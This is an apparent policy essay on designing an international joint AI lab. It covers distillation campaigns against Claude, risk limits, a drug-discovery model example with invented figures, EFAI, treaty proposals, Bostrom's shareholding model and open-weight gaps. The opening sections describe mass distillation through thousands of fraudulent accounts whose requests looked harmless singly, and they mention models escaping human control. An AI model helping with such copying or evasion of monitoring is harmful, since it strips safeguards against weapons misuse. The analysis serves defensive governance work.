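Companies do this on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese firms of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A single request could look harmless, and the pattern appeared only across many accounts. One of the firms moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic expects models copied this way to lose the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons.

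In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is generally a legitimate technique, but they call these campaigns malicious and describe them as the core of the companies' AI development. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

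China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation is common practice and technically neutral, and accused Washington of a double standard. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, adds that American companies have distilled Chinese models. Chinese officials had reportedly given a similar answer in private talks in July. According to an American official quoted by AsiaOne, they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

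The agencies' strongest claim is doubtful. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The claim of large-scale copying is easier to believe because Anthropic traced accounts to particular companies, though the company has a commercial interest in the dispute.

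A joint lab would have less protection against copying than Anthropic has, because its members would have genuine accounts. If 10,000 scientists in one country each asked 50 questions a day, they would make 16 million exchanges in 32 days. A cap low enough to prevent copying would therefore also prevent ordinary work. Unless the treaty defined which distillation is forbidden, a member caught distilling could fairly answer that everyone does it.

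The definition should cover models of any size trained on the lab's answers without permission, because such a model can be small enough to fall below the compute limit. Inspectors would need the right to examine training data. The American agencies also recommend detecting suspicious patterns, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. A joint lab should rule out altering answers, because it would be secretly giving a member state bad information, perhaps through a hospital's account. Openly suspending the suspected copier's access, with a right of appeal, would do less harm.

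These measures would slow copying but not stop it. The lab should assume that any ability it offers to thousands of users will eventually appear in other models, with weaker safeguards.

### Fixed limits or an overall score

Members could settle all these conflicts by agreeing on the highest acceptable risk of theft and of catastrophe, rejecting every option above either limit, and choosing the most beneficial of the rest. Alternatively, they could measure all the goals on one scale and choose the option with the best overall score, so that a large enough benefit could justify extra risk. Bostrom's calculation does this, using years of life as the scale.

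MacAskill's plan for Forethought combines the two approaches. He ranks political feasibility first, then an at least temporary monopoly, then preventing any one country from controlling superintelligence. He ranks benefits for outsiders and avoiding permanent decisions lower. But he also recommends looking for the most feasible plan that achieves both the monopoly and the protection against dictatorship, which in effect makes those two goals conditions any plan must meet.

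An overall score counts the people harmed by delay. It also avoids absurd results near a boundary, such as a 0.05% risk limit that rejects a malaria cure at 0.051% and accepts a slightly better painkiller at 0.049%. But the score depends on guesses about rare disasters, and a government that wants a product can adjust its guesses until the score favors the product. Limits are harder to manipulate, and auditors can check whether the lab respected them. States may also agree on a maximum acceptable risk even when they disagree about how much a medicine is worth.

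A limit of zero could block everything, as could MAGIC's demand for proof. Members should therefore weigh benefits against risks when they set the limits, then apply them without reopening the argument for each product. They could review the limits every few years and apply any change only to models the lab has not yet started. This rule will sometimes lead to deaths that a more flexible one would have prevented, but a lab with no competitor and many impatient owners should probably risk being too rigid rather than too flexible.

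### Sixty states and a drug-discovery model

Suppose the lab has a model that greatly speeds up drug discovery but could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and 60 signatories want it. The lab has four ways to respond:

| Option | Security | Safety | Control | Cost to the lab | Benefit to the 60 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | 60 more places to steal from | Users can remove the safeguards | Nobody can recall a copy | Very low | Full use, for states with chips and engineers |
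| Monitored remote use | Weights stay inside, but answers can train a copy | Monitors may miss a dangerous request | The lab can cut users off, perhaps unfairly | Computing and monitoring | Quick help for their own scientists |
| Queries inside the lab | Few answers leave | A specialist checks every answer | The lab sets the queue and sees members' research | Reviewers and secure rooms | Slow help, mostly for states with drug researchers |
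| Finished drugs | Almost nothing about the model leaves | Only the lab's own staff could misuse it | The lab chooses which diseases to treat | Trials, factories and delivery | Medicine without needing scientists, after years of trials |

MacAskill's draft treaty would rule out releasing the weights. Under the draft, a model is secure only if nobody can realistically make it unsafe, and anyone with this model's weights could retrain it to be unsafe. The draft's definition of "safe" is too strict to help with the other choices, because a safe model must be unable to help rogue actors develop new biological weapons. Read literally, that definition excludes this model even if it never leaves the lab. The treaty's safety test should apply to the model together with its guards, monitors and access rules.

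The next table compares the options using invented figures. The last two columns show lives saved minus expected pandemic deaths, first for a pandemic that kills 20 million people (roughly as many as Covid-19) and then for one that kills 50 million (a common estimate for the 1918 influenza).

| Option | Lives saved a year | Chance a year of causing a pandemic | Net lives, 20 million deaths | Net lives, 50 million deaths |
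|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights | 200,000 | 1% | 0 | −300,000 |
| Monitored remote use | 150,000 | 0.2% | 110,000 | 50,000 |
| Queries inside the lab | 80,000 | 0.02% | 76,000 | 70,000 |
| Finished drugs | 60,000 | 0.005% | 59,000 | 57,500 |

Remote use gets the best overall score if an engineered pandemic would kill about as many people as Covid-19, but queries inside the lab score best if it would kill as many as the 1918 flu. The ranking changes at about 39 million deaths, and nobody can predict the death toll that precisely. Remote use is also likely to become more dangerous over time, as copies trained on the model's answers spread.

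Suppose the members had set a limit of 0.05% a year, which keeps the total risk over 20 years just below 1%. That limit rules out both sharing the weights and remote use. Of the remaining options, queries inside the lab save the most lives. The drugs would then save 70,000 fewer lives a year than with remote use, and the lab should tell the 60 states so.

Review time would limit how many queries each state could make. Fifty reviewers who each worked 1,600 hours a year and spent two hours on each query could handle 40,000 a year, or about 670 per state. A lab that served only visiting scientists would mostly help members that already have a drug industry, so the lab could let states without drug researchers exchange some of their queries for finished medicines against diseases common in their own countries.

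Meanwhile, the lab could build a narrower version of the model, trained without the most dangerous data on pathogens, and have outside biologists try to misuse it. The biologists would need to show that remote use of this version carried a quarter of the original risk. The lab should publish that target at the start, so that the 60 states know what they are waiting for.

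## Checking real and proposed projects against the requirements

A limit on risk, like the other requirements, is only useful if outsiders can check whether the lab meets it. A state deciding whether to join can ask for specific documents and records. A clause in the founding treaty is some evidence that the lab will meet a requirement, but evidence from a working lab is much stronger.

| Requirement | Evidence on paper | Evidence from a working lab |
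|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | A treaty banning other training above a stated limit, ratified by the states that host most of the world's AI chips | A record of inspectors stopping a run by a powerful company or ministry |
| Secure | A stated security level and a date for reaching it | A report from outside testers who tried to steal dummy weights and failed |
| Safety first | A board with the power to halt work, and a standard of proof agreed in advance | A safety case that the board rejected, and computing records showing that work stopped |
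| Jointly funded | Each member's share of the cost and the penalty for paying late | Audited accounts showing that the lab could survive the loss of any one payer |
| Fairly shared | A formula, and a rule on who can cut a state off | Bank records of payments to states that have no vote |

Much of the evidence in the right-hand column comes from cases where somebody important did not get what they wanted. If a safety board has approved every model, an outsider can't tell whether the models were all good or the board is weak.

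### Europe's new lab

The real project closest to a joint lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's announcement (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026), it will be an open, non-profit research lab for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing power for universities. Telecompaper reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

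EFAI may have launched eight months late. *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described a very similar "European Frontier AI initiative", driven by France, Germany and the Commission, that was due to launch in late March and may be the same project. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* also lists physical AI and world models, which are systems that predict how their surroundings will change, as priorities of the earlier plan. EFAI's founders likewise want to go beyond large language models.

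The first phase has more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of seed money over five years. They include the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl. Their commitment averages €160 million a year, which Anthropic spends in about two days. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public machines. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so this equals about 11,400 chips running constantly. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, this computing time would be worth $200 million a year.

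*Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank CFG, estimated that such a lab would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. EFAI would have roughly €1.9 billion over five years, about a seventeenth of that estimate, even if the computing time comes on top of the €1 billion.

The announcement does not name the type of chip. If the chips match Nvidia's H100 and run at the speed assumed earlier, a year's allowance comes to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train Grok 4. EFAI would also need most of its compute for experiments. If its final training runs took 10% to 23% of the total, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, its largest model each year would use about as much compute as GPT-4 did in 2023. That is a lot of compute for a university group with a new idea, but far too little to lead the frontier by scale.

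EFAI would exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MAGIC's proposed ban after two and a half days. It would stay below the 10^27 FLOP limit in MacAskill's proposed ban even if it used all five years of its computing time on one model.

An open lab does not need to keep its methods secret, so most of the precautions in RAND's higher security levels would defeat its purpose. It still has to protect its training data and code from sabotage, which is harder on public machines it does not control.

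EFAI's stated aims are to keep talent in Europe, produce scientific breakthroughs and help create start-ups. The founders want to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body through which several EU countries can run a digital project together, and the Commission has promised to speed up the approval. The lab has an advisory committee, whose members include the Polish computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). A committee that only advises cannot stop a training run, so any power to halt dangerous work would belong in the lab's statutes. If EFAI released a model above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, European law would still require it to test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

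The statutes must also set how the seven countries vote. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* recommends moving away from consensus, citing the trouble earlier European projects had with it. That is good advice for choosing research projects quickly, but a small member might reasonably want a veto over changes to the statutes.

### What the two treaty proposals specify

The main proposals for a monopoly have no money or staff, so only their texts can be checked. The MAGIC proposal is the clearest about the ban and the order of work, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would judge the proof of safety. The proposal gives aims for security, funding and benefits, but no target level or formula.

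MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" includes a draft treaty with equity shares for funders and a formula for states in good standing, so it does better on money. It is weaker on exclusivity, because members may train above the limit with the project's permission, and on safety, because it would speed up development first.

A detailed plan also makes its faults easier to find. The gaps in MacAskill's voting plan are visible only because he gave percentages, and MAGIC might turn out to have worse gaps if someone specified its numbers.

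### Buying shares instead of building a lab

A government could also try to spread the benefits of AI without founding a new organisation. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, and that people and governments worldwide own the shares. He calls this close to the status quo, and offers it for comparison with other plans rather than out of strong conviction.

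In the fullest version, a single "AGI Corp" is based in the United States and listed on the stock market. Governments help it get ahead, perhaps by subsidising it and restricting its competitors' access to chips. Foreign states, including rivals, can buy shares, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all of humanity hold a significant portion. The American government can block unsafe products or halt development, but promises not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell.

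The argument rests on property rights, which courts and investors already understand, whereas a new treaty body would have to earn their trust while AI was changing quickly. Wide ownership also gives powerful people in many countries a personal reason to oppose a seizure, and gives rival states something to gain from a project they don't control. The arrangement can also start at once. Bostrom points out that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project, and that one with staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep secrets. A company can have owners everywhere and still employ only people it has vetted, and a joint lab could usefully copy this.

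Bostrom also argues that shareholding is fairer than an American government project. He compares them by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, 4.2% of the world's people would own the whole project, giving a Gini of about 1 − 0.042 = 0.96. Bostrom estimates the Gini for world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

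Shareholding does less well on the same test when the alternative is a joint lab. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. If their citizens owned everything equally, the Gini would be 0.91, about the same as for shares. If they gave a tenth to everyone else, it would fall to 0.81, and dividing all the benefits equally among the world's population would bring it to zero. Bostrom accepts that more inclusive arrangements are possible, but doubts that people with power and money would agree to them.

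One objection is that poor people cannot afford shares. If AGI Corp were worth $1 trillion, a stake matching the Democratic Republic of the Congo's share of world population would cost about $13 billion, roughly a sixth of the country's yearly output. Bostrom replies that most realistic alternatives would give the Congolese even less, and that charities or governments could buy shares for them. Taxes on the profits would also spread some of the money. If AGI made the world extremely rich, even small donations might be enough to provide for everyone, though Bostrom does not want to rely on that.

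Shares may also carry little control. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. If the company's founders kept 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the bottom class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. A rival state that bought the full 20% would have less than 2%. Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread, but a company's founders would have strong reason to choose a structure like this.

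Rivals would probably continue with their own projects. The American government might refuse to export the best models, and a Chinese shareholder's dividends would not make up for a weaker army. Bostrom concedes this and claims only that shareholding might lead rivals to hurry less. Shareholding could matter more if everyone became convinced that racing was extremely dangerous.

An AGI company would be harder to protect from expropriation than the comparison with ordinary companies suggests. American defence firms protect themselves partly by spreading factories and jobs across many political districts. Bostrom expects an AGI company to have fewer jobs to offer, to be blamed for unemployment and to earn profits that would tempt any government. The remedies include legal commitments, data centres in several countries and perhaps hardware that several parties could disable by acting together.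 These largely overlap with MacAskill's safeguards and share their weakness, which is that the host can still take a running model.

The American order of June 2026 shows that owning shares in an AI company does not guarantee access to its technology. Foreign funds, including Singapore's GIC, had already invested in Anthropic. The order left their shares alone but cut foreigners off from the company's two best models.

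Safety depends almost entirely on the host government, and Bostrom warns that ordinary regulation may be too slow. The suggested remedy is very close contact between the company and the government, through regular meetings, officials inside the company or an oversight board. This would increase the government's influence over the company and give shareholders more to fear. If there are several companies, one that gives up a harmful but profitable product may lose the business to another. Listing on the stock market also requires disclosures that could reveal secrets to competitors.

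The table applies the checklist to all four cases.

| Requirement | EFAI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | No, by design | Yes on paper, above 10^24 FLOP | Partly, above 10^27 FLOP, with permits for others | Optional, with one favoured company or several |
| Secure | Low secrecy, by design | Measures but no target level | Split keys for stored weights only | Depends on the company and host |
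| Safety first | Depends on the statutes | Rule but no standard of proof | Partly, after speeding up | Depends on the host |
| Jointly funded | Yes, with most of the announced cash from companies | Promised, with no formula | Yes on paper, in proportion to equity | Yes, by investors |
| Fairly shared | Open science, for those able to use it | Promised, with no formula | Formula for 10% of equity | Mostly for those who can buy shares |

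EFAI is the only one of the four with a new budget. It is also the one that gives up most of MAGIC's requirements, which probably helped seven governments agree to it.

### Open models three months behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

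If that gap lasted, a joint lab without a ban would be guarding a lead of only three months. The lead could still be worth stealing. If the lead earned the lab $100 billion a year, three months of it would be worth $25 billion, 25 times the budget of the largest attack RAND describes. But if SL5 precautions slowed research by 10%, the lab would lose about five weeks of progress a year, and its whole lead in two and a half years.

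Access to the lab's models would lose its value even faster. If the lab shared only older models to reduce misuse, or if the safety board took six months to approve each model, a signatory could probably download something better for free. The lab would have to offer things that nobody can download, such as computing power, clinics and finished medicines.

Defenders of a monopoly can fairly reply that the gap exists when open developers may train whatever they like, and that a ban would apply to those developers too. MAGIC's limit is low enough to stop any modern frontier model, open or closed, but MacAskill's is so high that the makers of today's open models could carry on as before.

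Defenders can also say that followers keep up partly by copying. American agencies accuse Moonshot, which makes Kimi, of distilling American models on a large scale. A joint lab could prevent this by selling no access to its models, but then its signatories couldn't use them either. Nobody knows how much the gap would grow, since better engineering and algorithms explain some of the followers' progress.

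Three months may understate the lead that matters most for safety, because Raschka compared only models that the public can use, and companies may have stronger ones in-house. The gap also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap about twice as long in hacking skills. That would give defenders more time to fix their software, but it is still a short head start for a treaty organisation.

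The best reply is that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, even a short lead could be decisive, which would make the lab's secrets more valuable and a theft far more dangerous. At the recent pace, better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, so a three-month lead makes a lab about 1.3 times as efficient as its follower. If research went ten times faster, three months would contain 30 months of progress at the old pace, and the leader would be about 13 times as efficient. The follower would speed up too, but three months later. This argument depends on a large acceleration, and MacAskill has become less confident that the acceleration will be explosive.

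None of these replies solves the problem of models that people have already downloaded. A treaty cannot recall them, and their owners can keep improving them with too little compute for inspectors to notice. If governments took two years to negotiate a ban, and downloadable models stayed three months behind the best ones on sale, anyone could own a model as good as the best one on sale 21 months into the talks, and the monopoly would cover only later models.

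It would also need China, which is home to the leading open-weight developer. If China stayed outside and the gap held, the joint lab's monopoly on any new ability would last about three months. A designer who cannot get China to accept the ban should plan for a lab without a monopoly, and spend less on secrecy and more on safety research that other developers can use.

### The Paris call

Governments have so far agreed to much less than a ban. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration with four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

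The signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. The framework would focus especially on misuse, including for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results.

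A further commitment is to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent outside evaluation. In a country with weak standards, a company can comply strictly with them and change very little.

Neither the testing framework nor the compliance commitment limits compute, so a signatory could follow both and still race. They would help a joint lab mainly with safety cases, because the lab's board could compare a model's results with those of other developers. Three of EFAI's seven founders (Finland, France and the Netherlands) have signed, and they could ask that EFAI's statutes require the same tests and outside evaluators.

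The declaration is still open to new signatures. The list published on 9 November did not include the United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI or Moonshot.
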